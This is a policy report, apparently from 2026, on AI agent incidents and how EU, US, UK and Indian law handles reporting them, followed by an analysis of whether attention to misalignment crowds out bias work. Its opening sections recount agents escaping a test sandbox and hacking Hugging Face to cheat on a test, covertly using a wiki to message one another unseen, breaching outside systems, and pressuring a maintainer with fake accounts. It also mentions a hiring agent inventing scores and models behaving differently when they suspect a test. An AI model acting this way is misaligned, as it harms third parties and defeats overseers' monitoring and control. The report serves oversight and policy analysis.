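In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, they did it to cheat on the test. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary security breach, but no outsider had attacked OpenAI's models. The cause was much the same kind of misalignment that led the hiring agent to invent scores. OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented security incident, while experts cited by Soares saw it as an example of losing control over advanced AI.

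Two earlier cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September. In one, outside researchers found that agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI called this case misalignment.

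The other case concerned RubyGems, an online software registry that in May suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Researchers allege that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm this, and that the agents used the site only for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information. If the researchers are right, the case was both an attempted breach and misalignment. Even by OpenAI's account, its agents used somebody else's site in a way nobody had intended.

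In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's explanation that a Gemini model found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. By that account, the model was supposed to break into something but mistook the target, which is closer to a malfunction than to an unintended goal.

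In July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and says no harm resulted. In its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute treats the event as an alignment failure. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

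| Incident | Breach of an outside system? | Misalignment? | How the authorities found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German wiki, spring | Unauthorised use, no theft | Yes | OpenAI filed a report with the EU, on an undisclosed date |
| RubyGems, May | Disputed | Yes | Outside researchers published it in September |
| Medicare portal, June | Yes | Probably | The Australian government learned of it in September |
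| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | OpenAI reported it to the EU |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | Yes | Unclear | Anthropic briefed the European Commission before going public |
| UK institute's test, July | Attempted | Yes | The institute is a government body |
| Google's test, disclosed in September | Yes | Unclear, possibly a mistake about scope | Google disclosed it publicly |

OpenAI's two labels fit the damage from the incidents better than the cause. Only Hugging Face had a break-in to clean up, but OpenAI's agents did something unintended both there and on the wiki.

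Whether any of these events counts as loss of control depends on how strictly one reads the term. Stix and colleagues would probably call most of them deviations, because people could contain them fairly easily once they noticed them. The wiki is the hardest case to dismiss because, although its agents did little damage, nobody at OpenAI could correct behaviour that the company's monitoring had missed for two months. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, refers plainly to "loss-of-control incidents".

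### The European Commission's response

The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August, within days of the first disclosures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four powers: the Commission can demand documents and information, test a model or have experts test it, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine. It can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Before it orders anything, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which it can then make binding. Detailed rules on testing models and on fining proceedings entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

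On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The EU sent AI companies two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. News reports usually say that more than 30 companies received the requests, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places them in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, connects the figure of 30 with copyright. She said that the safety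 questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission left out others because it was already in close contact with them. So it is misleading to say that the EU questioned 30 companies about rogue agents.

Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Protecting a model includes stopping "humans or AI" from stealing it. An AI that steals a model, perhaps by copying itself, would be a clear case of misalignment, but the Commission put it under security.

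The Commission's tone sharpened on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Researchers published their account of RubyGems the same day. A week later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems.

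By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission sent follow-up questions in November, and on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that formal probes could open that month.

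The AI Office took about three and a half months to move from its first requests for information to a possible formal probe. This may be a reasonable pace for a new regulator with new procedures. But outside researchers discovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and such requests are of little use if the regulator does not know what to ask about. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

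### When a developer has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so alarming behaviour by a model does not qualify on its own.

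The EU code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that misalignment that causes neither has no obvious deadline. OpenAI could therefore have to report an event within five days if it calls the event a cybersecurity breach, but perhaps not at all if it calls the same event harmless misalignment. The code narrows this gap in one case, because it counts a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach.

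Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious" narrowly because it reported the Hugging Face incident, the most damaging of the known cases, but not the RubyGems one. Reuters reported in early September that Regnier had confirmed receipt of a report on the wiki incident, but Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported it. Both could be right if OpenAI sent a report that it did not consider required by the Act. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI delayed it unduly.

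Reporting an incident carries little legal risk for a developer. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a report can bring bad publicity and further questions, so a developer has some reason to interpret an ambiguous reporting duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

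Counting near misses could close the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm, as well as those that did. Under that definition, OpenAI would have to report the wiki and RubyGems incidents even if no one could show damage. But any agent that invents a result could have caused harm, and a small AI Office could not read a report on each one. A workable rule would need some other threshold, such as the agent entering a system without permission or evading its developer's monitoring.

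The industry's own arrangements had the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement between leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and dangerous capabilities. None of these categories clearly covers a model that misbehaves on its own. The institute found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal one specifically for misalignment.

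The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 73, on which the European Commission has published draft guidance. The duty will matter little until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. After that, a provider might have to report a hiring agent that discriminates, because discrimination breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. If the agent invented scores but this affected all groups equally, it would be harder to argue that this was a serious incident. The duty therefore covers bias more clearly than misalignment, whereas the duty on model developers mostly concerns larger harms.

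### The same incidents under other laws

California's SB 53 comes closer to making behaviour itself reportable, because it covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also covers injuries or deaths from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The breach of Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold, so OpenAI would have to report it only if the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

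The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill. A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines a developer as anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, so the model did not have to be on sale.

No federal law requires such reports. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, instead subpoenaed records from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The agency asked about "AI safety incidents", a term broad enough to cover both breaches and misalignment.

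UK law places no general duty on developers to report misbehaving models. If an agent hacked a British company and exposed personal data, the company would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner. The duty to report therefore falls on the victim, who knows what the agent took but has no access to the agent. A criminal case would also be awkward, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and there may be no such person if the agent acted on its own initiative.

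India's six-hour rule likewise covers unauthorised access to computer systems, so an Indian company in Hugging Face's position would have to report the break-in. The Indian government's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, which could also record misalignment, but the law would not yet require anyone to report to it.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | Deadline | A breach like Hugging Face | Unintended use like the wiki |
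| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Model developer | 5 or 15 days under the code | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Unclear |
| California | Model developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Only with deception and a higher catastrophic risk | Only with deception and a higher catastrophic risk |
| UK | Usually the victim | 72 hours | If personal data are at risk | Probably not |
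| India | Usually the victim | 6 hours | Yes | Possibly |

### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. If the AI Act does not cover such models, OpenAI may have reported the breach without having to, and the Commission may be unable to change how OpenAI tests them.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk, including loss of control, apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", so they cover models that have not been released. This reading makes practical sense because a duty that began at release would come too late to prevent harm during testing. Developers often test their most capable models before they have finished the safeguards, and the events of 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders at that stage.

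Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market", which are a poor fit for a model that has never been on sale. Constantin reports that other lawyers go further and argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

The wording of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that it does not cover models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. However, the Act uses that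 phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

Under a middle reading, a developer would have duties only for models it eventually releases, but those duties would reach back to the start of training. The Act would then cover part of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had released Sol, one of the two models involved. This reading fits the text fairly well, but a developer's duties during a test would depend on a release decision it might not have made yet. A developer could also avoid these duties when testing its riskiest models by never releasing them.

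Some of the Commission's strongest powers may not help much with unreleased models, even if the Act covers them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". A company cannot recall a model it never supplied to anyone. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a developer can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He would rather have regulators specify precautions, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

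The sceptics have the better textual argument about models that a company never releases. The Commission has a stronger case when the developer has signed the code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, because it can check whether the developer kept its promise to reassess risks after a serious incident.

### How the agent got in, and why it tried

An investigator who treats the Hugging Face breach as a security matter will ask how the models left the test environment and entered the company's servers, which leads to repairs such as closing the flaws, changing passwords and building a stronger test environment. One who treats it as misalignment will ask why a model that was supposed to take a test attacked a third party instead, and will examine what training rewarded, whether the model understood that the target was real, and whether it would do something similar in an ordinary job.

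The security repairs are useful whatever the model's goals are, which is why Stix and colleagues strongly emphasize limiting access. But these repairs protect outsiders only while the model is in the test environment. An employer who buys a hiring agent has to let it open files and send messages, and strengthening the developer's test environment does not remove any tendency the agent has to cheat.

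The UK institute investigated the second question by replaying the July scenario with changes. When researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it took the target for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test.

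As far as public accounts show, the EU's first requests mostly concerned the first question. Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Asking this treats escape attempts as possible, but a developer could answer fully without explaining why a model tried to escape. Outside evaluators might discover the reason if they had enough access, but as Virkkunen described them, the requests concerned how much access evaluators get. The additional questions on Article 55 may have gone further, since that article also covers loss of control.

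In November the Commission came closer to asking what had caused the incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a question about the models rather than server security. A company would find it hard to explain a change in its risk assessment without saying something about what had caused the incident, though it could say very little.

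A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that, outside the formal requests, the Commission was discussing planned changes to "alignment and control" techniques with OpenAI and other developers. No other public account comes closer to addressing the second question. In informal talks, developers can decide how much to explain. If the Commission opens formal probes, it could use its power to test models directly and repeat the kind of experiment the British institute ran, at least on models the Act covers.

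## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from another

The incidents of 2026 made loss of control a matter for regulators and prime ministers. Critics have long feared that such attention comes at the expense of people AI already harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. The House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

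Some people complain that work on loss of control takes attention from bias and security, and others complain of the reverse. Both complaints assume that one risk can gain attention only if another loses it. Researchers have counted how often policy documents mention each risk, but they have much less evidence on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

### What US federal documents mention

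*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI, including bills, enacted laws and executive orders. The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The paper scored how well each document covered 24 risks, using three levels. The lowest score meant no mention of the risk, the middle score meant a few sentences at most with no specific measures, and the highest meant clear, detailed measures, typically a paragraph or more.

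| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

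Almost nine times as many documents mention security as mention AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to misalignment. But drafters who mention security usually say little about it. Those who mention discrimination are almost twice as likely to include detailed measures, perhaps because they can borrow from decades of civil rights law.

Whether bias gets more attention than loss of control depends on what one counts. Between 87 and 171 documents, or 13% to 25% of the total, mention discrimination or unequal performance. The number is a range because some documents may mention both. Even the low end is well above the 38 documents on misalignment. However, "dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-proliferation, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. If documents on dangerous capabilities count too, the range for loss of control is 123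 to 161, or 18% to 24%. The two ranges overlap, so the counts don't show that federal drafters pay more attention to bias than to loss of control in this broad sense. Drafters clearly mention security more than either.

Some documents may also deal with misalignment under another name. Hung and colleagues found 261 documents (38%) that mention a lack of capability or robustness, the category for systems that perform unreliably. A clause requiring a hiring agent to "function reliably" would probably fall in that category, even though it would also forbid the agent from inventing scores.

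### How far to trust the counts

Many of the 684 documents are proposals. By comparison, Congress enacted 147 AI-related laws between January 2020 and March 2025, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). That report is from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains AGORA, the archive that Hung and colleagues used. Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, so a section of a flood-monitoring act about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order.

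AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it. This lowers the count for bias more than the count for misalignment. Title VII, for example, isn't counted, though it covers hiring with or without AI, while few general laws deal with an AI system that pursues its own goals. The real gap in federal law is therefore probably larger than 87 documents on bias against 38 on misalignment. The counts also leave out state laws, including California's SB 53.

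The same omission complicates a comparison of economic sectors, which was the main purpose of the study. Hung and colleagues took experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is, converted them from a scale of 1–5 to a scale of 0–1, and subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents.

For example, a sector with the top rating of 5 that appears in 30% of the documents has a gap of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Finance had the largest gap of any sector. But finance is already heavily regulated under general laws, so a bank's customers may be better protected than the gap suggests. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the gaps as a guide to where to look, not as proof of weak regulation.

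Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored the documents. Researchers chose it after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which developed the method with CSET, found that language models sometimes count a document as covering a risk merely because it contains language about governance. Such errors matter most when the numbers are small. If the model had wrongly scored five documents' coverage of misalignment as detailed, the true share would be 13.2% instead of 26.3%. Five such errors on security would lower its share only from 22.0% to 20.5%.

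The initiative has applied the same method to more than 1,000 documents in AGORA, including some from outside the US. Security was again among the five risks covered in the most documents, along with governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five with the least coverage were AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Bias and misalignment were in neither group.

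This larger mapping does not independently confirm the federal counts, because it uses the same archive and scoring method, and most of its documents are also American. The MIT AI Risk Initiative based it on a snapshot from 23 March 2026 and says a systematic validation study is still under way.

### Attention compared with severity

Uneven attention would be reasonable if policymakers wrote most about the worst risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

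For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. It also shows how many of the 684 federal documents mention each risk.

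| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 or 160 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 |

The count for weapons is uncertain because the appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps the definitions of weapons and fraud.

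Severity explains little of the difference in attention among the five risks that experts rated most severe. Their average ratings are within 0.05 points of one another, yet 12 times as many documents mention competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) as mention concentration of power. Security, discrimination and misalignment are not in the experts' top five, although drafters mention security more than any other risk.

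The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, or 9% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They gave false information a lower chance than 17%, but more than twice as many federal documents mention it as mention misalignment. On this evidence, misalignment gets less attention than its rated severity justifies. But it was also one of the risks the experts disagreed about most. Some doubted that today's AI systems can have goals of their own, while others thought misalignment could quickly become catastrophic.

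A scale that runs up to a million deaths suits some risks better than others. One expert on discrimination, who cited AI used in hiring, credit and healthcare, gave a 70% chance of "substantial" harm and a 30% chance of "severe" harm. The expert was certain that the harm would be at least substantial but gave no chance of "catastrophic" harm. A government that ranked risks by their chance of catastrophe would therefore put discrimination low on its list.

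The experts also rated only the risks they knew about. Of these experts, 125 had expertise in misalignment and 100 in discrimination, so partly different groups rated the two risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do.

In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%. Under this limit, an expert who had already named three risks would have to drop one to add misalignment, whereas an expert giving severity ratings could rate all 24 risks as severe. A parliament's timetable is more like the three-risk question because its time is limited.

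### Why a scoring of 21 instruments looks different

Alignment ranks first in a different selection of texts. In 2026 an analyst scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, declarations and company policies on how well they deal with 29 risks in eight categories. The 21 texts included the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A text scored 0 if it did not address a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if it also had a way to enforce them.

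"Alignment and control" had the highest average of the eight categories, at 1.04. Governance and institutional risks followed at 0.85, then security and conflict at 0.73. Economic and systemic risks came last at 0.30. Even the highest average is barely above the level for a mention. None of the eight categories is specifically about bias.

The choice of texts explains part of the contrast with the federal counts. The analyst picked prominent instruments relevant to the most advanced AI, including the safety policies of leading developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3 on alignment, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. Without those two companies, the average score would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91 for alignment and from 0.85 to about 0.82 for governance, so alignment's lead would shrink by more than half. Hung and colleagues counted only federal documents, so company policies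 could not affect their result.

The scores are also uncertain because only one person assigned them, and distinguishing a mention from a provision takes judgement. Alignment leads governance by 0.19 points, so the lead would disappear if a stricter reader took one point off 19% of the alignment scores. A scorer who treated every clause on human oversight as a provision on alignment could easily produce a difference of that size. The analyst published the scores with the supporting excerpts, so others can check them.

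The two results are compatible. Most US federal documents do not mention misalignment, while a small group of well-known texts, some of them voluntary, cover it more than other risks. People who disagree about whether governments neglect loss of control can therefore each cite a result that supports their view. The same problem arises with public benchmarks, where the choice of tests largely determines which risks appear neglected.

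### Why counts cannot show crowding out

Neither result shows that one risk took attention from another, because the counts of 332 and 38 could have arisen in several ways. Drafters might have left out misalignment to make room for security, which would be crowding out. They might never have considered misalignment. Or work on security might have made them more willing to mention misalignment, in which case fewer than 38 documents would have mentioned it without the security bills.

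A six-year total also doesn't show changes within the period. The 87 documents on discrimination could be spread evenly across it, or most could date from before January 2025, when a president who opposed much of this work took office.

Yearly figures would help, but percentages can mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 documents mention bias in one year, and 15 of 300 do so in the next. The share falls from 10% to 5%, even though more documents mention bias. If most of the extra documents were about rogue agents, a chart of the percentages would make it look as if that topic had crowded out bias.

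A fall in the actual number would be better evidence, but it could still have another cause. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, stopped working on bias because ministers told it to. To show crowding out, a researcher has to estimate how much attention one risk would have received if the other had received less. That requires either an experiment or a good comparison over time.

### An experiment on public concern

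*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

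Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several possible effects ("capability"), whether it would do so within ten years ("likelihood"), and how much it would matter if it did ("impact"). If the critics are right, people who read about existential threats should be less concerned about present harms than the control group.

The first study had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed ratings of present harms.

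| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance if all were false. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

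As intended, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first study. But they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Concern fell by 0.42 points in the second study, as the critics would predict, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the larger third study. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true change was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. However, half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so the headlines might still have had some effect in Britain.

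Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the increase in the first study was statistically significant after adjustment. The results therefore only weakly support the claim in the title of a forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A person who has just read that AI might destroy humanity may simply find it easier to believe that AI can also discriminate.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the complaint, that frightening headlines make the public care less about discrimination. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because participants could rate every risk highly, as the experts could in their severity ratings, whereas a minister has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions also test only one direction, so they don't show whether reading about bias makes people less concerned about loss of control.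 In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

Messages about existential risk may also be too weak to take much attention from other risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study did not test whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another, but if few people act on a message, it is unlikely to draw many campaigners away from other causes.

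### What would settle the question

A decisive study would measure a limited resource, such as staff hours, budgets or legislative time. Hung and colleagues found that several enacted documents took more than a year to go from proposal to law, including one that took 664 days. A committee that spends this long on one bill may have to postpone another. Researchers could follow the same committees for several years and check whether discrimination hearings become rarer after a committee takes up loss of control, compared with committees that never take it up.

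The AI Act will create an opportunity to test the opposite complaint in December 2027, when the duties on hiring and credit software start. A developer of advanced models that also sells such software will have new bias checks to do, while one that sells only models will not. Researchers could count the staff working on loss of control at both kinds of company before and after that date, and calculate

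effect = (change at companies with the new duties) − (change at companies without them).

Suppose that companies with the new duties go from 100 staff working on loss of control to 110, while the others go from 100 to 130. The effect is 10 − 30 = −20. The first group has more of these staff than before, but 20 fewer than one would expect without the new duties. That would be evidence of crowding out that a simple count of staff would not reveal.

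Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a reorganisation at one of them could dominate the result. Companies could also move people between teams on paper without changing their work, especially if both teams have "safety" in their names. To detect this, researchers would need records of what staff did, which companies have little reason to provide.

An experiment with auditors would be easier to control, and could also test whether grouping the risks matters. Each team of auditors would have 40 hours to examine the same hiring agent, which invents scores for unreadable CVs. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have to calculate selection rates for each group of applicants. Within each half, some teams would fill in a form with a single box marked "safe", and the rest would fill in a form with separate boxes for bias, security and misalignment. The researchers would count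 how many teams discovered the invented scores.

If fewer teams discovered them when they also had to calculate selection rates, the bias work would have taken attention from the search for misalignment. If the drop was larger with the single box, grouping would have increased that effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% of teams to 40%, the researchers would need about 97 teams in each of the four groups, or almost 400 in total. Detecting an additional effect of the single box, also of 20 percentage points, would take about twice as many. Few audit firms could spare that many people for a week, but students could do a first version, as they did the searching for *Null Compliance*.

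## Arguments for keeping the categories together or apart

Nobody has yet tested whether auditors miss more problems when bias, security and misalignment share one category than when each has its own, so the dispute rests on other evidence. Engineers and lawyers who favour separation point out that each kind of failure needs its own methods and rules. Those who favour joint management reply that one kind of failure often causes another, and they have new examples from experiments since 2025.

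### Different failures, different tools

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf makes the engineering case for separation. She defines alignment with human values as a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, and security means protecting the system from outside harm. She therefore objects to treating alignment as a kind of safety.

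Khlaaf also wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and to assess its risks within those limits. The hiring agent, for example, might be limited to English CVs in common file formats for office jobs. General models have no such limits, which Khlaaf thinks makes their risks infeasible to evaluate.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates how safety and security methods differ with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals whether noise has garbled it. But someone who deliberately alters the message can recalculate the checksum, so stopping them requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, an employer could catch damaged CVs by counting pages, but the count would not reveal an applicant's hidden instruction.

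A similar argument applies to legislation. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, warns that calling them all "AI legislation" may suggest that one big bill would be enough. LawAI advises lawmakers to identify the harm they want to prevent, then the actor best placed to prevent it. For example, it notes that the media describe both Colorado's original law on discrimination and California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk as landmark AI laws, although they address different problems.

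A framework that names specific harms may still have no category for misalignment. LawAI's six categories are misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. LawAI puts SB 53 under security threats, even though one of the law's reporting duties concerns models that deceive their developers.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) proposes separating rules by use. A program that only predicts who will repay a loan has one task, so an evaluator knows what to measure and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general model has no single task, so rules for all such models have to rely on features such as computing power, and become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise recommends that companies deploying AI assess particular uses instead of systemic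 risks.

This use-based approach suits the hiring agent, whose job is easy to describe. It would have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because the model had no customers and so no use to assess. A rule based on computing power is crude, but it can apply before a model has any users.

### The case for managing them together

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, accept that safety and security have different objectives. They argue that anyone managing AI risks should address both explicitly, because a vague term can allow one to be overlooked. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. In a technical report on one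 of Meta's Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which concerned the security of AI.

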